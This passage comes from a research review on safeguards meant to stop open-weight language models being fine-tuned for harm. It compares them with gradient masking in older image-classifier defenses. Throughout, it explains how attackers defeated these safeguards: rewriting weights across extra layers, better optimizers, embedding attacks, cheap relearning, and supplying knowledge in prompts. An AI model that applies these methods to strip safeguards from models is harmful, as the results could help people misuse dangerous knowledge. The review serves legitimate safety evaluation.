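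SpecDef's runs, by contrast, all ended because the model broke, usually by the first check at step 10. As with self-destructing models, the attacker can start again from the downloaded weights with other settings. The comparison used learning rates that suit an undefended model, and SpecDef is designed to make those rates too high.

SpecDef's evaluation included three optimizers that take curvature into account, which is a sensible adaptive attack. The best of these, Muon, worked against weak versions of SpecDef but diverged against strong ones. Earlier defenses were very easy to undo with such optimizers.

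Weak versions of SpecDef can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as it remains stable. At the lowest learning rate tested, low-rank fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took 580 steps to make more than 60% of its answers harmful. With a weak version of SpecDef, it took 16 steps, although at least one of the three copies had broken by then. The strong version also stops harmless fine-tuning, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This is a serious drawback for an open-weight model, since many people download one to adapt it.

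### A limit on slowing the attacker down

SpecDef fits the definition of gradient masking almost exactly. The model computes the same function before and after SpecDef is applied, so it keeps any harmful abilities it had, and its resistance to harmful training comes entirely from changes to the gradients. Rosati and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they prove that this kind of resistance has a limit.

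Their argument has two steps. In the first, they show that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the network's outputs unchanged. This assumes that the data are bounded and that the fixed parts of the network, such as activation functions, do not greatly stretch or sharply bend what passes through them. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks, and they extend it to common architectures under further technical assumptions.

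The second step concerns the cost of reversing the change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n layers. For any whole number k, an attacker can rewrite the model so that it gives the same outputs but no layer has a singular value above

M^(1/k)

and this takes at most (k − 1) × n additional layers. The idea is that a stretch of 1,000,000 is the same as two stretches of 1,000 or three of 100. If ordinary training can tolerate a stretch of 100 per layer, the attacker needs k = 3 when M is 10⁶ and k = 6 when M is 10¹². The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but the defender has to square M to double k. An attacker who knows enough about the defense can therefore restore fast training at a cost that is linear in model size.

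Experiments supported this. On a Llama model with one altered layer, the attack needed one extra layer against an α of 10⁵, two against 10⁶ and three against 10⁹. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio then returned to about 60% within 130 steps. On a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, the researchers estimated that the model would have to grow about four times for an α of 10⁵ and ten times for 10⁷. At 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Similar increases on a large model might deter a hobbyist but would not deter a well-funded group.

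The theorem gives an amount of effort that is always enough to undo a defense, but a particular defense may take less. SpecDef takes less because an attacker who recognizes the added layers can merge them with the layers they compensate for. Rosati and colleagues did not disguise the added layers, since the general attack would work anyway. They recommend such methods only for what they call safety, such as preventing accidental removal of safeguards, and not for security against deliberate attackers. They also claim that the limit applies to any method that works by slowing convergence, but the theorem covers only changes that leave the model's outputs the same. It would not cover a method that removed knowledge or moved harmful weights farther away.

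The attack closely resembles the change of variables that defeated Defense-GAN, in which the attacker searched over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. In both cases the attacker describes the same objects in different coordinates, where the gradient is useful again. Against Defense-GAN, the attacker had to find suitable coordinates, and these covered only the pictures the generator could produce. A SpecDef model started out in good coordinates, and the rewriting loses nothing, though it leaves the attacker with a larger model to train.

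### BECON and the case for flat regions

Nguyen and colleagues object to relying on the condition number alone. The usual bound limits how slow training can be, and a weak guarantee of progress does not prevent fast progress. (The same objection applies to the formula with L and D, which gives a number of steps that is enough, not one that is necessary.) For a strongly convex loss, they show that one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by no more than

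η × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient. In the valley with κ = 10,000 and η = 1/κ, an attacker who starts at a = b = 1 has a loss of about 5,000. After a single step it is 0.5. From then on, the gradient is tiny and each step removes only about 0.0001. The condition number is the same throughout, but a model released on the valley's side is almost undefended, while one released on its floor is well protected. A defender who wants slow training therefore needs both a large condition number and a small gradient.

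Their method, BECON, minimizes

safety loss + λ₁ × plateau loss + λ₂ × s_min − λ₃ × s_max

The safety loss trains the model to refuse. The plateau loss, as in Booster, is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of fixed length, but BECON gives more weight to the examples that the step affects most. The last two terms stand in for the condition number, since nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large model. BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient for each. Under an approximation to the Hessian, the smallest squared gradient length, s_min, sets an upper limit on σ_min, and the largest, s_max, sets a lower limit on σ_max (apart from a constant). BECON widens the gap between s_min and s_max. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that σ_min fell and σ_max rose in one module of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

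BECON did well in tests that imitate a hosted fine-tuning service. In one, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The share of harmful answers was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number terms added, 10.4% with only the plateau term added, and 3.7% with the full method. On some other combinations of model and data, the condition-number terms alone did about as well as the full method.

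In the open-weight tests, the attack used only harmful data and ran for longer. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that were harmful after low-rank fine-tuning for different numbers of passes through the data.

| Defense | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
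| Booster | 1.4 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

All five defenses had nearly the same final results. Booster, which has no condition-number terms, did slightly better than BECON from 20 passes onward, so those terms had no visible benefit in this test. Most of these figures come from a single random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass attack with three seeds, BECON's results ranged from 24.6% to 27.5% and RepNoise's from 15.7% to 44.4%. They conclude, fairly, that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

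BECON's results looked better in two other tests, but these were much shorter. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced at most 5.9% harmful answers, though the rate was still rising after the fifth and last pass, and the test had no undefended model for comparison. BECON also strengthened an unlearning method on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Relearning from 60 examples brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 63% without BECON and 36% with it. Unlike SpecDef, BECON still lets people fine-tune the model for most harmless tasks. It lowered scores on three of four general benchmarks by between half a point and five points, and raised the score on the fourth.

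### Is a small gradient resistance?

BECON deliberately gives the attacker a weak gradient at the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues write that gradient descent there "has little to follow", which could serve as a description of gradient masking. They discuss a related worry, that a small harmful gradient might mean the model has already become harmful. Their answer uses two inequalities for a strongly convex loss:

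‖g‖² / (2σ_max) ≤ harmful loss − its minimum ≤ ‖g‖² / (2σ_min)

If ‖g‖ is 0.1, σ_max is 100 and σ_min is 0.0001, the harmful loss could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 50 above its minimum. A model can therefore have a small gradient and still be far from harmful in its behavior. In a direct test before any attack, the BECON model gave harmful answers 0.7% of the time, about the same as a model with ordinary safety training.

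This shows that the released model is safe as it stands, but not how far its weights are from harmful ones, because the inequalities measure only how far the loss is above its minimum. BECON's theoretical guarantee doesn't settle this either. Over many steps, it requires small gradients along the attacker's whole path, but BECON flattens the loss only around the starting point.

The tests can't distinguish between a flat region that slows the attacker and a longer distance to the harmful weights. Harmful answers rose from 1% after 5 passes to about 50% after 50, and either explanation would produce a similar rise. All the attacks used ordinary fine-tuning. None used an optimizer designed for badly conditioned losses, which is an obvious choice against a defense that tries to create one. In one measurement that didn't depend on gradients, Nguyen and colleagues changed the weights in random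 directions and found that BECON stayed safe over a wider range than Booster. But random changes to billions of weights would rarely produce harmful behavior even if harmful weights were close by, just as random noise rarely fools an undefended image classifier.

Rewriting a model as SpecDef does is a more direct check because it changes the gradients but not the function. Rosati and colleagues applied a weak version to the released RepNoise model. At the lowest learning rate, 10% of the original model's answers were harmful after about 2,600 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The rewritten copy, which started with the same answers, reached 70% in about 40 steps and still wrote fluently. RepNoise's resistance in that setting therefore came from the form of the weights rather than from distance between the model and harmful behavior. Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise may work by reducing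 curvature. BECON's flat region might fail in the same way, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test.

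## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defenses described so far all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language and facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to hazardous biology. If a model never learned the subject, its resistance to harmful fine-tuning should not depend on a hidden gradient.

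### A word list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91% of the web text, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labeled documents checks the rest and discards those it rates as too close to the subject. Building and running the pipeline took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

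O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared three models. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase only, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that all three models trained on the same number of tokens.

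The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, and count the most probable answer as its choice. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 25% on both versions.

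| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering did little harm to general ability. When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They stayed clearly above chance on multiple choice, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the remaining questions are partly guessable. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, both gained only about two points.

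They then fine-tuned the models on papers about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked copies of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. They report that the filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as the models with post-training safeguards. Among ten earlier papers they surveyed, the longest comparable attack ran for 3,000 steps and most ran for far fewer. They concede that 10,000 steps is still not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

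### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models with the ordinary next-token loss. Unlike TAR or Booster, their method has no term that penalizes an attacker's progress, so nothing in it is designed to flatten or distort the gradients. Fine-tuning on the missing subject continues pretraining, and there is no obvious reason for it to work less well. The attacker mainly lacks information. A better optimizer can reduce the number of training steps, but it can't supply facts that are in neither the model nor the attacker's data.

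Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts and an attacker has text covering 200 of them. If a model has learned all 1,000 and a safeguard suppresses them, training it on the 200 may bring back the other 800. A model that never learned the subject would learn only those 200 and whatever it can infer from them.

Several results fit this account. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data without medical text, then fine-tuned them on medical articles. These models' loss fell gradually, while the loss of a model that had learned some medicine and then gone through unlearning dropped almost at once.

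Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, a medium-sized model did worse mainly on those families. It had not made up for the missing data by generalizing from the remaining viruses.

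One of their results also shows why the unrelated-data test used on RepNoise and TAR needs a control. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model, which had trained without any viral proteins, on laboratory measurements of non-viral ones. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The model had no hidden knowledge of viral proteins to recover, so it had probably become better at predicting the effects of mutations in general.

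### The price of putting it back

Missing knowledge can still be cheap to replace. Maiwald and colleagues almost fully restored their models' performance on viral proteins by fine-tuning on the removed sequences. This took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. They treat such a run as enough to recover the lost ability, but *Deep Ignorance* presents it as an attack that its models resisted. The cost of full recovery is therefore uncertain, but even ten times the $50 estimate would not stop a serious attacker.

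Data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect good training data to become the main obstacle for attackers. That figure includes writing test questions, which an attacker could skip, and the papers the team used for fine-tuning came from a public archive. Truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant data for protein models is already public.

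Estimates of how much more training it takes to undo filtering than unlearning vary widely. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered one, or 92 million if the filter had also removed neighboring subjects. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on unwanted text toward a random direction, needed only 13 million. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the removal of whole medical documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The ratio rose to 13 when the filter removed individual medical words and word parts from otherwise ordinary documents.

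Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the lowest estimate of how much data it takes to undo filtering, in *DETER*. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text for a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training the filtered model on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel, was enough to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. Removing individual tokens raised this to 230,000, and applying RMU to the filtered model raised it to 150,000.

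A model can't learn medicine from one novel's worth of text, so much of this result is probably due to the measure, which was average loss on medical articles. That loss also depends on the articles' style, layout and common vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions instead. A filter can keep a model from knowing facts for a long time even if its loss on the same subject recovers almost immediately, so anyone who claims that a filter is durable needs to specify which of the two they mean.

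Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Missing documents can't explain this difference, because neither model had learned from them in the ordinary way. Suppression may have moved the weights farther from medical competence, or it may have made the gradients on medical text less useful. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked best against each model, which makes the crudest kind of gradient masking less likely. But the main attack was ordinary fine-tuning, and a method that trains a model to suppress a subject needs the same adaptive tests as TAR.

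### Larger models

Filtering removes more ability as models grow. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones that had the same loss on medical text. Their largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation when they removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's skill in any subject comes mostly from general knowledge of language, while more of a large model's skill comes from text on that subject.

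It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that as models got larger, the fine-tuning needed to catch up shrank as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew. The disagreement may arise because Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining data for every model, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

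### A long attack, but a narrow one

The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* lasted longer than those on other safeguards, but it was less varied. The main comparison used four runs, two of full fine-tuning and two of low-rank fine-tuning, all on the same collection of papers. Mixing in harmless text did not make the attack stronger. The plots show the average and spread of the four runs, although an attacker would keep the best one. TAR's revised biology tests used 26 attacks, and the nine in *TamperBench* include fine-tuning on jailbreaks and fine-tuning in several languages.

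Attacks that don't change the weights had mixed results. Prompts with worked examples worked better against the filtered models than against the circuit-breaker models. An attack on the activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, but not when the answers were scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack relied on a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

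The data used in the attack makes a large difference. In the relearning comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model passed 60% within 126 steps when trained on WMDP-Bio questions instead of papers. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only 52.8% on the full test. The attack may have taught the model to exploit the answer options. The 405 questions that can be answered from the options alone make up 32% of the test, so a model that got all of them right and 35% of the others would score 56% without learning any biology. The attack may also have taught the model real facts. Either way, the 10,000-step result applies to one kind of training data, and an evaluator can't assume that other kinds would take as long.

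The evidence for filtering has some of the same gaps as the early evidence for TAR, including averaged results and little variety in the attacks. But the explanation for why filtered models resist attack doesn't rely on those tests alone. If a better attack works in a tenth of the steps, the original estimate of the steps needed was too high, but the attacker still has to provide the missing knowledge.

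### Where filtering fails

An attacker can provide the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely prevented this, and also made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on activations. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This limits the harm a model adds when the document states the answer outright, though a capable model might still help a novice understand and apply it.

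O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a filtered model on deliberately false biology texts, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, which worked well with token filtering but not with document filtering. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

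Filtering does much less against behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, and more vulnerable to prompts with worked examples. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which a model can learn from text almost anywhere in its training data.

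Useful science can also be hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on questions about biology, which they had wanted to preserve. Casper and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filters also make mistakes. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in an evaluation set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents made up over a third of the evaluation set and are much rarer on the web, so the share of false alarms there is probably higher. Missed documents matter more for safety than false alarms. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective, although a stricter filter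 could compensate, with some loss of other knowledge.

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. propose a way to tolerate missing labels. During pretraining, they direct what the model learns from labeled hazardous text into a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. (Shilov et al. do this by setting some gradients to zero during training, which is unrelated to gradient masking as a defense.) Unlabeled text on the same subject then tends to affect mostly those weights too. When Roland et al. left half of the training data unlabeled, a filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, while a model trained with separate weights matched one that had completed 60%. Their fine-tuning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the lost ability.

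### What developers say they filter

According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Google, Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite a test by OpenAI researchers in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and they think success may depend on the details of the filter. They add that missing information in model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, makes it hard to compare filters.

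Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the ability lost to filtering came back.

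## Where the two histories match and where they differ

The table sorts fourteen language-model safeguards by whether they mask the gradient an attacker follows. "Shown" means an attack succeeded once it handled the gradient better, without more training. "Suspected" means the design rewards a useless gradient or some test result points to one. "Absent" means only that no test described so far points to masking.

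| Defense | Effect on the attacker's gradient | Nearest image-era case | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDef | Ill-conditions it by rescaling weights | Defensive distillation, which inflated the logits | Shown |
| TAR | Makes it explode in the first steps | Exploding gradients | Shown for some attacks |
| RepNoise | Possibly flattens it | Masking learned from one-step adversarial training | Suspected |
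| Booster | Flattens it at the released weights | Saturated networks | Suspected, but brief |
| BECON | Flattens and ill-conditions it | Saturated networks | Suspected |
| SEAM | Opposes it to the gradient for ordinary tasks | Honeypots, which lure attacks into a trap | Suspected |
| Circuit breakers | May shrink it by enlarging activations | Noise detector, which failed against a new objective | Suspected, weakly |
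| CTRAP, SDD | Leave it usable but try to make following it ruinous | Honeypots | Absent |
| Vaccine, VAA, latent adversarial training | No intended effect | Adversarial training | Absent |
| PATCHER | No intended effect | Adversarial training | Absent |
| Data filtering | Leaves it alone | None | Absent |

Masking has been shown in two of the fourteen safeguards and is suspected in five. The 2018 study found that seven of its nine image-classifier defenses relied on masking. The count may be lower for the safeguards partly because outsiders have not examined most of them as closely as the 2018 study examined its nine defenses.

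SpecDef is the only safeguard in the table that clearly has obfuscated gradients in the sense of Athalye and colleagues, because it is the only one whose design causes the masking. Any masking in the others comes from training, which makes it harder to find. An evaluator of thermometer encoding could identify the step that had no slope and replace it with a smooth one. TAR's exploding gradients arise somewhere in eight billion weights, with no single part to replace, so an evaluator has to infer the fault from how attacks behave.

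Two of the entries are debatable. RepNoise could arguably rank higher. Rewriting it in SpecDef's way cut the number of steps needed for a successful attack from more than 2,600 to about 40. Rosati and colleagues also rewrote an undefended Llama model, which cut the number from 293 to about 33. Rewriting therefore speeds up harmful training in general, but it also removed nearly all of RepNoise's advantage, as one would expect if it lay in the gradient. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different thresholds and at least one of the rewritten Llama copies had broken by the end.

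SEAM is a debatable case for a different reason. Its harmful gradient points toward harmful behavior, and Zloczower and colleagues describe defenses of this type as penalizing attackers who follow the gradient, not as hiding it. But an attacker who wants a capable model still has no useful gradient, and SEAM is still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. Kuo and colleagues used such attacks to get a SEAM model to fulfill most harmful requests.

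### Masking and narrow fitting

Many of these safeguards failed because their designers had fitted them to one short or narrow attack, a problem that has little to do with masking. To distinguish the two failures in a simplified way, suppose harmful behavior lies at a distance D from the released weights and an attack moves a distance v toward it in each step, so the attack needs about D/v steps.

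Masking lowers v and leaves D unchanged. If D is 1 and masking cuts v from 0.05 to 0.0005, the attack takes 2,000 steps instead of 20, until someone finds a better gradient and it takes 20 again. A defense fitted to a short attack may leave the gradient intact. If it raises D/v from 500 steps to 800 and its developers stop testing at 600, it looks unbreakable. A defense fitted to a narrow attack has a large D along the route the simulated attacker took and a small D along some other route.

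The six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested mostly failed against an ordinary attack that ran for longer, which suggests they were fitted to short attacks. PATCHER was fitted too narrowly, since it held up much better against harmful data like its own than against one unfamiliar collection. TAR had both problems. Its gradients exploded, and it resisted one kind of attack only after its training included a simulation of that attack. Among the image defenses, ensemble diversity was fitted to short attacks, and the MNIST classifier that Square Attack broke was fitted too narrowly.

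Repairing a safeguard depends on whether it fits too narrow a range of attacks or masks gradients. Training against longer and more varied simulated attacks is a sensible response to a narrow fit. It may do nothing about masking, and could make it worse, because producing useless gradients is one of the easiest ways for a model to score well against a simulated attacker.

### What repeated

In both fields, the inventors of a defense usually chose the attacks that tested it, and those attacks usually failed. Tamirisa and colleagues criticized some earlier safeguards because their inventors had tested them against only a few attackers. Qi and colleagues then made much the same complaint about Tamirisa's own defense, TAR, because most of its 28 test attacks were variations on a single attack.

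Outsiders also overturned the results quickly. Athalye and colleagues posted their study in February 2018, before the conference that had accepted the nine defenses took place. Circuit breakers appeared in June 2024, and a month later *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported the embedding attack that succeeded every time. Qi and colleagues released the first version of their paper four months after TAR.

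These outsiders mostly stayed within the defenders' own threat models. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker can often defeat a defense easily by ignoring its stated threat model, but that only an attack within it shows the original claim to be wrong. Qi and colleagues likewise used only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack that RepNoise and TAR claim to resist. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open weights, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations without any training and with far fewer resources. Successful attacks of that kind are a serious criticism because they show that a threat model was too narrow to be much use, but they do not show that the inventors' measurements were wrong.

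The two histories are similar partly because the same researcher helped examine both kinds of defense. Nicholas Carlini helped write the 2018 study, its 2020 successor and the paper on RepNoise and TAR, and people who have found a fault many times tend to look for it again. The reversals also came quickly partly because the defenders were open about their work. Schwinn and Geisler thank the inventors of circuit breakers for releasing their code and models and for helping with the evaluation. A safeguard whose inventors released neither code nor models would probably take longer to refute, so its record would look better even if the safeguard were no stronger.

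Data filtering fits the pattern less well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model failed much sooner in an outside test than in their own, but it still outlasted all the earlier safeguards at the same learning rate.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

The bleakest comparison of the two fields is *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr first released in February 2025. They argue that the image problem was only a toy version of real security problems, that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that the language-model versions are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Another decade of work may therefore produce little.

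Limits on an attacker are harder to define for model weights than for images. In image research, the limit is called the perturbation budget. If no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels, a person sees essentially the same picture, so the correct label cannot have changed. Robustness within that limit was necessary for real security, though not sufficient, and it let researchers compare defenses. No limit on changes to a model's weights has a comparable meaning. A limit of 1,000 training steps mostly reflects how long the evaluator was willing to wait. Image research offers no precedent for attackers who can retrain the model, because nobody studied them. Such an attacker could simply train the classifier to be inaccurate.

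A successful attack proves less when there is no limit on the attacker's data and computing power. With enough of both, someone who holds a model's weights could overwrite all of them and train whatever they liked, so a safeguard can only increase the amount an attack requires. Its eventual failure is evidence of a flaw only if the attack required little data and computing power.

The cost a safeguard can impose on attackers also has a limit. A sensible attacker won't spend more on removing it than on training a comparable model from scratch, and won't try to remove it if another open model does the same job. Rosati and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who can train from scratch or copy the model's abilities into another model.

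Researchers disagree about what the attacker wants. Rando and colleagues assume that an attacker who can extract the harmful information need not preserve the model's general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues, like Rosati and colleagues, count a collapsed model as a successful defense. Self-destructing models make sense only on this second view, which fits an attacker who wants help with a long project better than one who wants the answer to a single question.

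The second difficulty is finding strong attacks. An attacker can change 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and over two million times as many in a model with 8 billion weights. The evaluator also has far more settings to choose. Three learning rates, three optimizers, three schedules, three datasets and two kinds of fine-tuning make 162 combinations, and running each with five random seeds takes 810 attacks. Few research groups can run that many on a large model, so most test a small sample, which may miss the attack that works. Principled defenses are also harder to find. A guarantee like that of randomized smoothing, which covers only changes below a certain size, has little value when the attacker can make changes of any size.

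Evaluation is the third difficulty, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and *Position* lists several problems with this. Judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attack, attackers can fool them, and a defense with a filter similar to the judge will score well without stopping the attacks the judge misses. Non-experts also struggle to judge answers, because they can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

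The embedding attack on circuit breakers shows how much scoring can matter. Better optimization alone raised its success rate to 57.2% on one model and 51.7% on the other. The rest of the rise to 100% came from checking many answers to each request and counting the request as broken if any of them was harmful. That rule is fair for a security test, since an attacker needs only one harmful answer, but it gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, then 20 harmless answers will produce at least one false alarm 33% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand and concluded that their figure was probably not too high. The judge had made the opposite mistake more often: of 20 answers it had passed as harmless, three were harmful.

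WMDP-Bio defines error clearly, because each answer to a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong, but it measures only a proxy. Evaluators of weight-level safeguards therefore have to choose between a clear definition of error and a realistic one, a choice that image researchers mostly did not face.

### How far the pessimism goes

*Position* includes the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than securing an image classifier. A classifier has to label some pictures "cat" and not others, while a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a forbidden request into innocent questions, so it is hard to define what the model should never answer. Unlearning faces a similar problem, since a developer wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons but keep closely related biology.

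Another objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. The reply is that this may be progress only in the average case, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. Both claims can be true. TAR slowed many fine-tuning attacks but barely affected others, so whether it counts as progress depends on which attacks one expects.

The paper's analysis is less pessimistic about open weights than its title. It assesses six research areas for seven kinds of difficulty, and does not list reproducibility as a problem for either unlearning or models meant to resist fine-tuning. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so researchers can't be sure of reproducing an earlier attack on it. Released weights stay the same, so Qi and colleagues could test the exact models published for RepNoise and TAR. Weight-level defenses resemble image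 defenses in this one respect, and reproducibility let outsiders correct the record on image defenses.

The paper also predates the largest study of data filtering. It describes exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, and treats this as out of reach for whole subjects because the relevant material has no clear boundary. Filtering comes close to exact unlearning for the documents it catches, but the boundary problem remains for the documents it misses.

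They advise separating two kinds of research. Work on real-world security can show that a system is breakable even if "harmful" remains vague. Work meant to build understanding should address small, well-defined problems, as the image field did with its perturbation budgets. For weight-level defenses, a sensible version would fix the base model, the attacker's data and the computing budget in advance. Researchers would learn little about attackers with more data or computing power, but they could at least tell whether one defense was better than another.

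### Is a higher cost worth having?

If safeguards in the weights can only make attacks harder, the practical question is whether they are worth building. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns whether ordinary users will weaken a model by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether any adversary can do so on purpose. They concede that a defense may make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case at all, and that this could still be valuable.

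The strongest case for weight-level safeguards is as protection against accidents. Rosati and colleagues suggest that slowing harmful training could also keep a model from learning bad behavior that its training happens to reward. Gradient masking is much less of an objection here, because a user who isn't trying to break the safeguard won't look for a better gradient, so even a masked one may protect the model. The safeguard must still permit harmless training, which SpecDef does not, and survive it, which RepNoise did not.

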